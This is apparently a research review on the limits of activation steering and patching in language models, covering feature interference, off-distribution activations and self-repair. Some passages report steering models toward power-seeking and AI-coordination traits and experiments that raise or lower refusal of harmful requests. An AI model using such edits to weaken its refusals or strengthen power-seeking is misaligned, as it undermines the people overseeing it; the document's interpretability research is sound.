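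The styles became significantly weaker with every method as the number of vectors grew. Averaging dilutes each vector, so it could weaken the styles without any interference. Dilution can't explain the decline with separate layers or orthogonalized vectors, though. Contradictory goals are also an unlikely cause, because the benchmark groups styles that complement each other. However, many of the vectors were weak or unreliable even alone, and some lost much of their effect when Subbiah and colleagues moved from simple questions to summaries and emails.

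### Which features are active together

The angle between two features doesn't settle how much they interfere in normal use. If they are never active at the same time, their overlap makes no difference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between two SAE features as

ρ × π × M

The effective interference between two features is ρπM, where ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Suppose M is 4 for two pairs of features. The first pair has a cosine of 0.5 and is active together on one token in 100,000, so its effective interference is 0.00002. The second has a cosine of 0.05 but is active together on one token in ten, so its effective interference is 0.02, a thousand times as much.

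Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the most constrained versions, the overlap across all features rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. They attribute this to training separating the features that are often active together and leaving other pairs overlapping. When they loosened the constraints, some features that were often active together kept a positive overlap that helped reconstruct the activations, so overlap isn't always a defect, even between such features.

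A broad edit changes which features are active together. The main SAEs in these experiments had 16,384 features, with about 40 active on each token. If all features are in use, an average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. Turning on 20 features at every token makes all 190 of their pairs active together at every token. Training put little pressure on the model to separate most of those pairs, so overlaps that were harmless before could start to cause harm. Turning features off doesn't create this problem.

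That is only an inference, because Costa and Tolooshams measured unedited activations and didn't test behavior. They also caution that effective interference doesn't by itself imply harm to behavior.

### What orthogonalizing removes

If interference causes much of the decline, removing the overlap should prevent it. The standard way to orthogonalize two vectors of length 1 is to subtract from one the part that lies along the other:

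v₂′ = v₂ − (v₁·v₂)v₁

Adding v₂′ leaves the reading along v₁ unchanged, but it changes the reading along v₂ by only 1 − c² instead of 1, where c is the original cosine between v₁ and v₂. Restoring the full change requires scaling v₂′ to a length of 1/√(1 − c²). That length is 1.13 for a cosine of 0.46, a small increase, but 2.03 for a cosine of 0.87. Orthogonalizing closely related concepts therefore reduces interference, but it either requires a much larger edit or weakens the target effect.

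*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses a different form of orthogonalization, mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat. It describes each activation by a set of coordinates, one per trait, and steers a trait by changing only that trait's coordinate. After conversion back to an ordinary activation, this change still adds a multiple of the trait's original vector, so the method changes only how much of each vector it adds. A later component that reads along one trait's vector can still pick up part of another trait's vector, which may be why some interference remains.

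One example is a psychotherapy chatbot that should be warm without being sycophantic. The unsteered model scored 85.0% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered sycophancy to 46.0%, but it also lowered warmth to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0%, which was 31.5 points below the unsteered model. Orthogonalizing the vectors recovered 12 of those points, bringing warmth to 42.0% at the same level of sycophancy.

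Ogasawara and colleagues think part of the remaining link comes from their data. Even after they orthogonalized, hardly any of their training examples fell into the region for warm but non-sycophantic text.

They also tested pairs of traits related to AI risk, including a desire for power and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. For each pair, they varied the strength of one trait and measured how much the other trait's score changed. Across the strongly overlapping pairs, with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87, the standard deviation of the other trait's score averaged 1.51 with plain addition. It fell to 0.83 when they used orthogonalized coordinates and set each trait to a chosen level, much as clamping does, instead of adding a fixed amount.

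Most of this improvement seems to come from setting the level. When Ogasawara and colleagues set the levels one after the other without orthogonalizing, the standard deviation averaged 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set second. The mean of the two is 0.67, lower than the 0.83 with orthogonalizing. Orthogonalizing made the result independent of the order, but it didn't reduce the average influence of one trait on the other.

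The same thing happens with nearly unrelated traits. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness had a cosine of 0.03, so orthogonalizing them could change very little. Yet the combined method reduced the influence of short-sightedness on wealth-seeking from 0.57 to 0.22.

Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap between the features themselves. They fine-tuned their SAE with a penalty on the squared cosines between features, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B after layer 13, and then fine-tuned the model around it on math problems. To test the edits, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another on 30 word problems about men. Across 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strictest one. The strictest penalty therefore removed about a third of the failures, and the model solved the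 problems about as well as before. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often under stricter penalties.

The evidence that the edits became more isolated is weaker. Miller and colleagues compared which features the model used with and without each swap. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the strictest penalty lowered the score only from 0.222 to 0.214, and the two milder penalties raised it. The strictest version also used only about two-thirds as many features, which could by itself make swaps cleaner. Each test swapped only one name, so the results don't show what happens as the number of edits grows.

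In these experiments, orthogonalizing removed between a third and two-fifths of the failures at best, and for pairs of AI-risk traits it improved little on setting the levels alone. Overlap therefore probably explains less than half of the decline when researchers steer several traits at once. It could explain more when many edits serve one goal, since their overlaps are more likely to line up, but none of these studies orthogonalized a growing set of such edits.

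## Activations the model never produces on its own

The interference explanation assumes that later components process an edited state as usual. Another explanation for the decline is that the state is too unusual for that. On ordinary inputs, a model's activations stay within a limited region of activation space. A large or broad edit moves them outside it, producing what researchers call off-distribution activations or divergent representations. Later layers were not trained on such states, so they respond unpredictably and behavior gets worse.

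The explanation could apply to the number of features edited as well as the strength of each edit. Turning on several features at once, each at a value it often takes, could create a combination that the model never produces on its own.

### How limited the natural region is

Activations have a fairly predictable length, at least on similar inputs. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the residual stream at the last token of TruthfulQA prompts in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The standard deviation of its length was only 2.5% to 7.3% of each layer's average, depending on the model. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation makes the activation 12% longer, or 1.6 to 4.7 standard deviations. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, text also broke down when the added vector was about half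 the typical activation length. But length can vary more between kinds of tokens, as it did between the prompt and the generated text in the Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) used a finer test. They took an activation from real text, rotated it toward a random direction without changing its length, and ran points around the resulting circle through one or more layers. The layers moderately lengthened vectors near the real activation and lengthened those farther around the circle much more.

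The researchers then tried artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. At many layers, the artificial ones got shorter instead of longer. At the best layer for each model, this difference alone ranked a real activation above an artificial one 96.5% of the time in Qwen, 98.3% in Llama and 99.7% in OLMo. Activations can therefore have the same mean and covariance as real ones without being ones that real text would produce.

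### Do edits leave the region?

Almost every edit to a model's activations produces an activation that no prompt would produce exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this is almost surely true of steering. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a difference-of-means vector has zero probability of producing one of those points. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token position almost surely fails to produce a match at the next.

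The proof applies no matter how far the edited states are from natural ones, though. It applies equally to a steering strength of 0.000001, which would have no visible effect. Edited states can explain worse behavior only if they are far from natural ones, not just different.

Grant and colleagues used earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another, to measure how far edited activations were from natural ones in Llama-family models. They tested three methods: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace that encodes some variable and patches only that subspace. With every method, the edited activations were farther from natural activations than a comparison set of natural activations was.

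The SAE test didn't change any features, so reconstruction error alone moved the states. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding the error back. Grant and colleagues also point out that states can diverge while the edit still has its intended effect on behavior, so divergence alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

### Mixing parts of natural states

Patching can create an unnatural state even though every value it copies comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues prove this with natural states that fill a disk of radius r around a center c. One state is at c + (r, 0) and another is at c + (0, r). Patching the second coordinate of the second state into the first gives c + (r, r), which is √2 r from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disk.

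They also prove, more generally, that arbitrary mixing is safe only if each coordinate can take any of its natural values regardless of the others. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

With more sources, the mixture can lie farther from the center. Suppose n states in n dimensions each lie at a distance r from the center c along a different axis, and we copy from each state the coordinate in which it differs from c. The mixture is then c + (r, r, ..., r), which is √n r from the center, or about 3.2r for 10 sources and 10r for 100. This is a worst case. If the states lie in random directions from the center, the mixture is typically about as far out as the originals.

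When all the copied coordinates come from one source, however, the mixture is never more than √2 times the radius r from the center, because the copied coordinates and the remaining ones each contribute at most r² to the squared distance. Copying all n coordinates reproduces the source, which is a natural state.

The off-distribution explanation therefore predicts that behavior will recover when the replacement is complete. Suppose that in natural states, 10 coordinates are always either all +1 or all −1. A patch copies k of them from a −1 state into a +1 state.

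| Coordinates copied (invented example) | Distance moved | Distance to the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0 |

If the total size of the change caused the damage, copying all 10 coordinates would do the most harm, whereas if distance from natural states caused it, copying five would. In a transformer, the equivalent of copying all 10 is replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position. This makes the rest of the run identical to the source run, however large the change, so size alone can't be what makes patching harmful. Steering has no equivalent of this full replacement, because adding more of a vector never turns one complete state into another.

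Finlayson and colleagues tested something close to the mixture of n sources. They shuffled each coordinate separately among real activations, producing unnatural combinations of natural values. Like the other artificial activations, the shuffled ones tended to shrink at many layers where real ones grow.

### Can later layers cope?

Most new prompts produce activations that never occurred in training, and models usually handle them well. Training therefore prepares later layers for unnatural states to some extent, but it is unclear how far from familiar states those layers still work.

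Finlayson and colleagues found signs that a model's layers correct unnatural states. When they inserted artificial activations into Llama, the activations' growth in length became more natural as they passed through further layers. A random vector of normal length moved almost immediately into the region of moderate growth that surrounds natural activations. A shuffled activation took longer but eventually showed the same growth pattern as a natural one. The layers also spread nearby states apart less around a natural activation than about 90 degrees away from it, which makes natural activations more robust to small changes.

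This could explain why modest edits do little harm. But the evidence is about the geometry of activations, not the quality of text, and some experiments removed nearly all context to isolate the MLP blocks.

A corrected state may also be natural but lead to the wrong behavior. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found separate attracting regions, which they call basins, for refusing and complying. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token position made the model refuse a harmless request. A badly aimed edit might similarly end in a basin for an unrelated behavior, and the model would then write fluently but do the wrong thing.

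### Harmless and harmful divergence

Leaving the natural region doesn't have to affect behavior. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. For example, if the next step multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the result is the same as without the edit. The later layers might also use only the sign of some value, in which case an edit can make the value unnaturally large without any effect.

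Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that assigns a state to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Natural A states activate either the first unit or the second, and natural B states activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to two B states makes the network classify both as A. One then activates the first unit, as a natural A state can, but the other activates only the third, which no natural state activates.

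For one of the two states, the edit hadn't found the network's normal mechanism for class A, though anyone looking at the output alone would conclude that it had. Averages of natural states can be unnatural too. With the weights in this example, the average of the two natural A states gets a score of zero, so the network doesn't assign it to A. Mean ablation could have the same problem.

An unnatural state can also bring the network closer to an unwanted outcome without reaching it. In a larger version of the network, another input pushes toward a third class, C. After the edit that activates the third unit, the network switches to C once that input exceeds 0.75, while no unedited state switches below 1.

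A second edit could raise the input to 0.8. The two edits together would then lead to C, although neither would on its own. Broad edits could fail in this way even if researchers had tested every component separately and found no side effects.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Patching a subspace can produce a similar illusion. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work in which a patch combined a direction that doesn't affect the network's output with one that is normally dormant.

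One example is a network that should output its input x, which is either 1 or −1. Its three hidden units have the values (x, x, 0), and its output is the first unit plus twice the third. The first unit carries x to the output. The second has no effect on the output, and the third would affect it but is always zero on natural inputs. The table shows what happens when we patch different parts of the run with x = −1 into the run with x = 1.

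| What we copy | Hidden units afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The second and third units | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| All three units | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |

The two runs differ along the direction (0, 1, 1) only because the second unit differs. Patching that direction adds half of this difference to the second unit and half to the third, which activates the third. The output flips as if the patch had changed the value the network actually uses.

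As the patch widens, the effect appears, disappears and then returns. A language model showed a similar pattern when it had to name the person who received a gift. Patching one direction in an MLP block pushed the model toward the wrong name, but patching the whole block didn't. A wider patch can therefore have a smaller measured effect because it removes an illusion, not because it damages the model.

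### Validity decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the off-distribution explanation as a formula in *Why Steering Works*. They edited Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B by adding vectors or changing weights, and measured the effects with pairs of answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. "Utility" is the log-odds of the model giving either answer rather than anything else.

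As strength increased, preference rose almost linearly and then leveled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions. The researchers explain both curves with a quantity called validity, D, which represents how well the later layers can process the edited state:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (sα + β) D(α) + b

utility = β′ D(α) + b′

Here, s is how strongly the edit pushes toward the concept, α₀ is the strength at which validity peaks, and L and p set how quickly validity decays. The values of α₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths. The formulas fit well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings.

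But a good fit doesn't show that leaving the natural region causes the decline. Xu and colleagues assume that validity falls with distance from natural states and that stronger edits move activations farther from those states. The fits use only edit strength, not measured distance, so they would be just as good if the total size of the edit caused the decline.

The formula for preference is also very flexible, so a close fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. It has nine adjustable numbers, and at large strengths its main term is proportional to α^(1 − 2p). Preference can therefore keep rising if p is below ½, level off if p equals ½, or fall back to b if p is above ½.

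Utility falls whenever the model becomes more likely to give a third answer, even a good one, so it is not quite a measure of coherence either.

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT, that favors the target answer while keeping both answers likely. On Gemma, steering vectors trained with SPLIT had a harmonic mean of 1.65 across the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative. On Qwen, the two methods scored nearly the same. The training doesn't use distance from natural states, so these results don't test the explanation.

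### Direction matters as well as distance

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that two edits with nearly the same length and direction can have very different effects, so the distance moved is not all that matters. They defined a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a word that signals the target behavior. They then estimated the loss's curvature, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector moves in each direction, and removed the part of the vector along the 15 directions with the greatest curvature.

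That part accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. For one Llama vector it was 2.6%, and removing it shortens the vector by 1.3% and turns it by about 9 degrees. Even so, the cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 settings where the models wrote full responses. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. The original vectors were supposed to strengthen refusal but lowered the rate to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned ones raised it to between 88% and 98%.

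On a sycophancy task with Llama, removing 5 directions gave the best result, and removing 25 gave a worse one.

Azizi and colleagues also steered along the high-curvature part alone. This left the wrong first word more likely than the right one on 53% to 100% of inputs. But steering along random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most settings, so this test is much less convincing than the one with full responses.

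The results with full responses show that a push's length alone can't predict damage. They are still compatible with the off-distribution explanation, because how unusual a push is also depends on its direction. If activations have a standard deviation of 5 units along one direction and 0.1 along another, a push of 1 unit is ordinary in the first direction but ten standard deviations in the second. Azizi and colleagues found that the high-curvature directions had little overlap with the directions along which activations vary most. This version of the explanation would require activations to vary unusually little along the high-curvature directions, and that finding doesn't establish whether they do.

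Layers also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their activations. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, pushed activations in Gemma-2-2B in ten random directions, by 1% of the activation's length. Steering tended to be less effective at layers where the logits changed more per unit of push (rank correlation −0.71, across 26 layers and five types of question). Depth may explain part of this, because steering worked better in later layers, where activations are often longer and a push of one unit is a smaller share of them.

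A slightly better predictor was whether the correct answer could already be read from a layer by applying the model's final output matrix (correlation 0.78). At the middle layers, Billa could recover the answers to factual questions with a small trained network but not with the output matrix, and steering there had no effect. So an edit that does no damage can still fail because it isn't in a form the rest of the model uses.

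A steering vector can also fit its own training examples poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two groups well. When the differences point in different directions, their average may suit few individual inputs, however it is scaled.

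Models also differ in how well they tolerate edits. In Dalili and colleagues' tests on toxic text, a method that rotates activations without changing their length raised perplexity from about 19 to 21 on Mistral-7B, but from 22 to 68 on Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping activations at their original length therefore doesn't guarantee natural text.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, a straight push will eventually move them off it, but a curved path can follow it. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) map activations into a space where curved patterns become straighter, take a step there and map the result back. They also add back the part of the original activation that was lost in the mapping. On artificial data with high curvature, this method moved activations about a third as far from the surface as straight steering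 did.

Raval and colleagues compared curved and straight steering on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, using four behaviors measured with multiple-choice questions. Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons. In Llama, for example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. For open-ended traits such as humor and rudeness, curved steering had the larger effect in only three of eight comparisons. In Llama, it raised trait scores by an average of 28 points, compared with 49 for straight steering.

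These comparisons measure the target effect but not coherence. The evidence that curved paths stay closer to the surface comes from artificial data. The curved method also adjusts the direction and length of the edit for each input, which could explain its advantage even if staying close to natural states doesn't matter.

Finlayson and colleagues kept the steering direction fixed but chose the strength separately for each input, so that the activation landed in the target's basin. When they steered from English to Chinese, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength. If every token counts as one or the other, the non-Chinese share fell from about 17% to 14%.

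For patching experiments, Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. It compares the patched state ĥ with h*, an average of natural states that encode the values the patch should produce:

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a DAS experiment on a Llama-based model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, training with the penalty instead of the usual objective cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

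Patches with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher for every 0.01 reduction in divergence. But the method requires examples of natural states with the right combination of values. These are easy to find in a constructed task but may be scarce for traits such as warmth and non-sycophancy together.

Another option is to leave an input alone if it is unlike the examples used to build the edit. Dalili and colleagues check the activation at the last prompt token and multiply the steering strength by

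min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

where r is the share of reference prompts that are closer to the examples, and p is a cutoff. The edit has full strength up to the cutoff and then weakens, reaching zero when a prompt is farther away than every reference prompt.

They tested a simpler gate of this kind with four methods for steering Llama-3.1-8B toward truthfulness. Accuracy on math problems and MMLU stayed close to that of the unsteered model, but the gate lowered truthfulness times informativeness by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Their own method, COBRAS, lost the most, scoring 68.1 in the main test and 63.6 with the gate. The unsteered model scored 43.0, so COBRAS kept about 82% of its gain.

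This gate checks the activation before the edit, so it protects unrelated tasks but doesn't make the edited state more natural. COBRAS still showed the usual trade-off within the target task. In the main test, it raised the share of truthful answers from 45.1% to 82.8% but lowered the share of informative answers from 97.6% to 84.9%. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar loss of informativeness when they added vectors to attention heads. Because COBRAS preserves the activation's length and steers toward activations from truthful examples, this loss probably comes less from unnatural states than from the kind of answer the edit makes more likely.

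## Redundancy: components that compensate when others are removed

Interference and unusual activations may explain why broad edits do harm. Researchers make broad edits partly because narrow ones often fail. When they remove a component that seems essential, other components may compensate, and the model's behavior hardly changes.

Redundancy means that more than one component can do the same job. A backup contributes little while another component works, and more once researchers remove that component. Self-repair is any change in the rest of the model that makes up for part of an ablation's effect, and only some of it comes from backups. Opposing components make the right answer less likely in the unedited model, so removing them can improve its performance.

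A single ablation doesn't always show whether a later component backs up the removed one or opposes it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two small systems. In both, an early component adds 2 points to the right answer's score. In the first system, a later component subtracts whatever the early one added, so the total is 0. In the second, the later component adds nothing while the early one works and 2 points when it doesn't, so the total is 2. Removing the early component changes neither total, even though its contribution was being cancelled in the first system and was fully replaced in the second.

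### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

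They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads.

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record which word came before the current one |
| Duplicate token and induction heads | 7 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
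| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are gone |

The negative heads make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers found the backups by accident while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that pushed the output toward the right name after the removal, and called the eight strongest the backup name movers.

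These heads were already active before the removal. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly followed the subject, John.

Both negative heads also lowered the right name's score less after the removal, and one of them began to raise it. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have raised, so removing the name movers leaves them less to counteract. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this experiment to these two heads, so that share of the apparent backup was reduced suppression.

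Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether the backups cause the recovery. In their version of the experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, increasing with each name mover removed. Random heads showed no such rise.

They then removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered performance by a further 0.57. So the backups do compensate for part of the loss. But their contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice that further drop, so other parts of the model probably compensated when the backups couldn't. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

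### How much of a loss the model repairs

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and removed one whole attention layer or one MLP block at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then measured how each later layer's direct effect changed, meaning the direct contribution of that layer's output to the logit of the model's top answer.

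Removing a middle attention layer lowered the answer's logit, but changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 raise the answer's logit more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. The deeper the removed layer, the more of the compensation came from these MLP blocks, and at layer 23 of 32 they supplied almost all of it.

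Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads while several models processed ordinary text. They defined

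self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model compensates for the difference, so self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of every model family tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the rest of the model more than made up for the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

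Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

when nothing else responds. Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in length has repaired more than half of the loss.

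Rushing and Nanda put normalization's contribution at around 30%, which they treat as only a rough indication. They describe this figure in some places as a share of the self-repair and in others as a share of the head's direct effect. Normalization affects a logit difference less because it enlarges both logits. If the gap between two names' logits is 3, the same 2% adds only 0.06. When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed in the indirect-object task, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect.

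Much of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons that normally counteract the head. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of the cases tested, though which neuron did this varied by prompt.

Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state it never reaches on its own. They also suggest that each layer may correct errors in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. If one head didn't do its task, a later head could then complete it. They also report some evidence against this idea, including heads for basic tasks that don't seem to have any backup.

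### Correction and recovery during steering

Some models correct their own layers even when nobody has edited them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly undo what the previous layer had written to the residual stream. The average cosine between neighboring layers' outputs was about −0.2.

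The researchers then varied how much of one layer's output the next layer received, from none to twice the normal amount. The more the next layer received, the more it opposed that output, and the relationship was nearly linear. When it received none, it often wrote in the missing direction instead, most strongly in early layers. The correction was also selective, undoing some directions almost completely while others grew by about half.

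The correction began to weaken above twice the normal amount. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is why steering sometimes needs extreme strengths, since the correction cancels a weak push but not a strong one. They didn't test this with steering vectors. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, so it can't produce the backup name movers.

A model can also recover later, through the text it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered toward body positions while explaining probability, it began with standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering continued. It restarted and improved this way in 3.8% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892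 answers.

This kind of recovery seems to depend largely on the model reading its own text. Given the off-topic openings without steering, the same model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering, it restarted less often, in 2% to 3% of cases, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer.

Text on the right topic doesn't fully explain what follows a restart, though. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. It isn't yet clear whether the correction is simply better context or triggers another mechanism.

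Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetitive text. But even at the strength with the most recoveries in that comparison, only about 1% of answers recovered, which is too few to have much effect on the average dose-response curves in the steering experiments.

### One task, several circuits

Backup components become active when other components fail. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of redundancy. They searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections between components that could do the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

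The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. As the researchers found more circuits, up to 20, the number of connections common to all of them kept falling. The researchers also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

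In the same study, removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit was still in place. This contradicts the idea that each circuit is a spare for the other. Either the few connections the two circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the network disrupts the second circuit when the first is gone.

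The search also favored circuits whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains this fall. Accuracy here requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, so a small set of connections may succeed without reproducing how the full model normally works. The experiment shows that many small circuits are sufficient for the task, but not that removing one would leave the model's performance intact.

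### A plateau and then a cliff

Suppose a model has ten components, any one of which is enough for a task. Removing the first nine neither hurts nor improves performance, and removing the tenth makes the model fail at the task.

With any form of redundancy, performance can only stay level or fall as researchers remove more components, as long as each component either helps or makes no difference regardless of which others are present. Averaging over prompts can make a sudden drop look gradual, because some prompts have more backup components than others, but the average can't rise if performance never rises on any individual prompt.

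An opposing component changes the result. In an invented example, component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, its backup B adds 3 only if A is missing, and component N always subtracts 1.

| Components removed | A and B only | With N, removed in the order N, A, B | With N, removed in the order A, B, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

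With only A and B, the score never rises. When N is included, the score rises and then falls if N is removed first. If N is removed last, the score drops below zero and then partly recovers. The same three components can therefore produce different curves, depending on the order of removal.

A reversal can also happen without an opposing component if the remaining components change what they do. If B added 4 instead of 3 when A was missing, removing A would raise the score from 3 to 4, and removing B as well would lower it to 0. Rushing and Nanda saw such overcompensation on individual tokens, but not on average.

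The negative head in GPT-2 is a real example of a component whose effect reverses when others are removed. Removing it from the intact model should make the correct name more likely, but removing it after the name movers should make that name less likely. A ranking based on the intact model would therefore get the sign of its effect wrong for the larger edit.

### Removal curves in GPT-2

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured a curve of this kind on the indirect-object task. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further, ranked its 32,491 connections by estimated importance, and kept only the top ones. The remaining connections received activations from a prompt with the two names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that is preserved, with the fully swapped run counted as zero.

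| Connections kept | Share removed | Faithfulness reached |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 51% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 88% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 85% |
| 512 | 98% | 70% |

Removing the first half of the connections lowers faithfulness by at most 5 points, and removing 97% of them lowers it by at most 15. Beyond that, faithfulness drops steeply. The slow initial decline doesn't prove redundancy, because Elimadi removed the least important connections first, and the curve would look the same if most of those had nothing to do with the task.

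The number of connections at which the curve levels off also depends on training. Elimadi trained a copy of the model to withstand small disturbances to its input, and that copy reached 95% faithfulness with only 2,000 connections.

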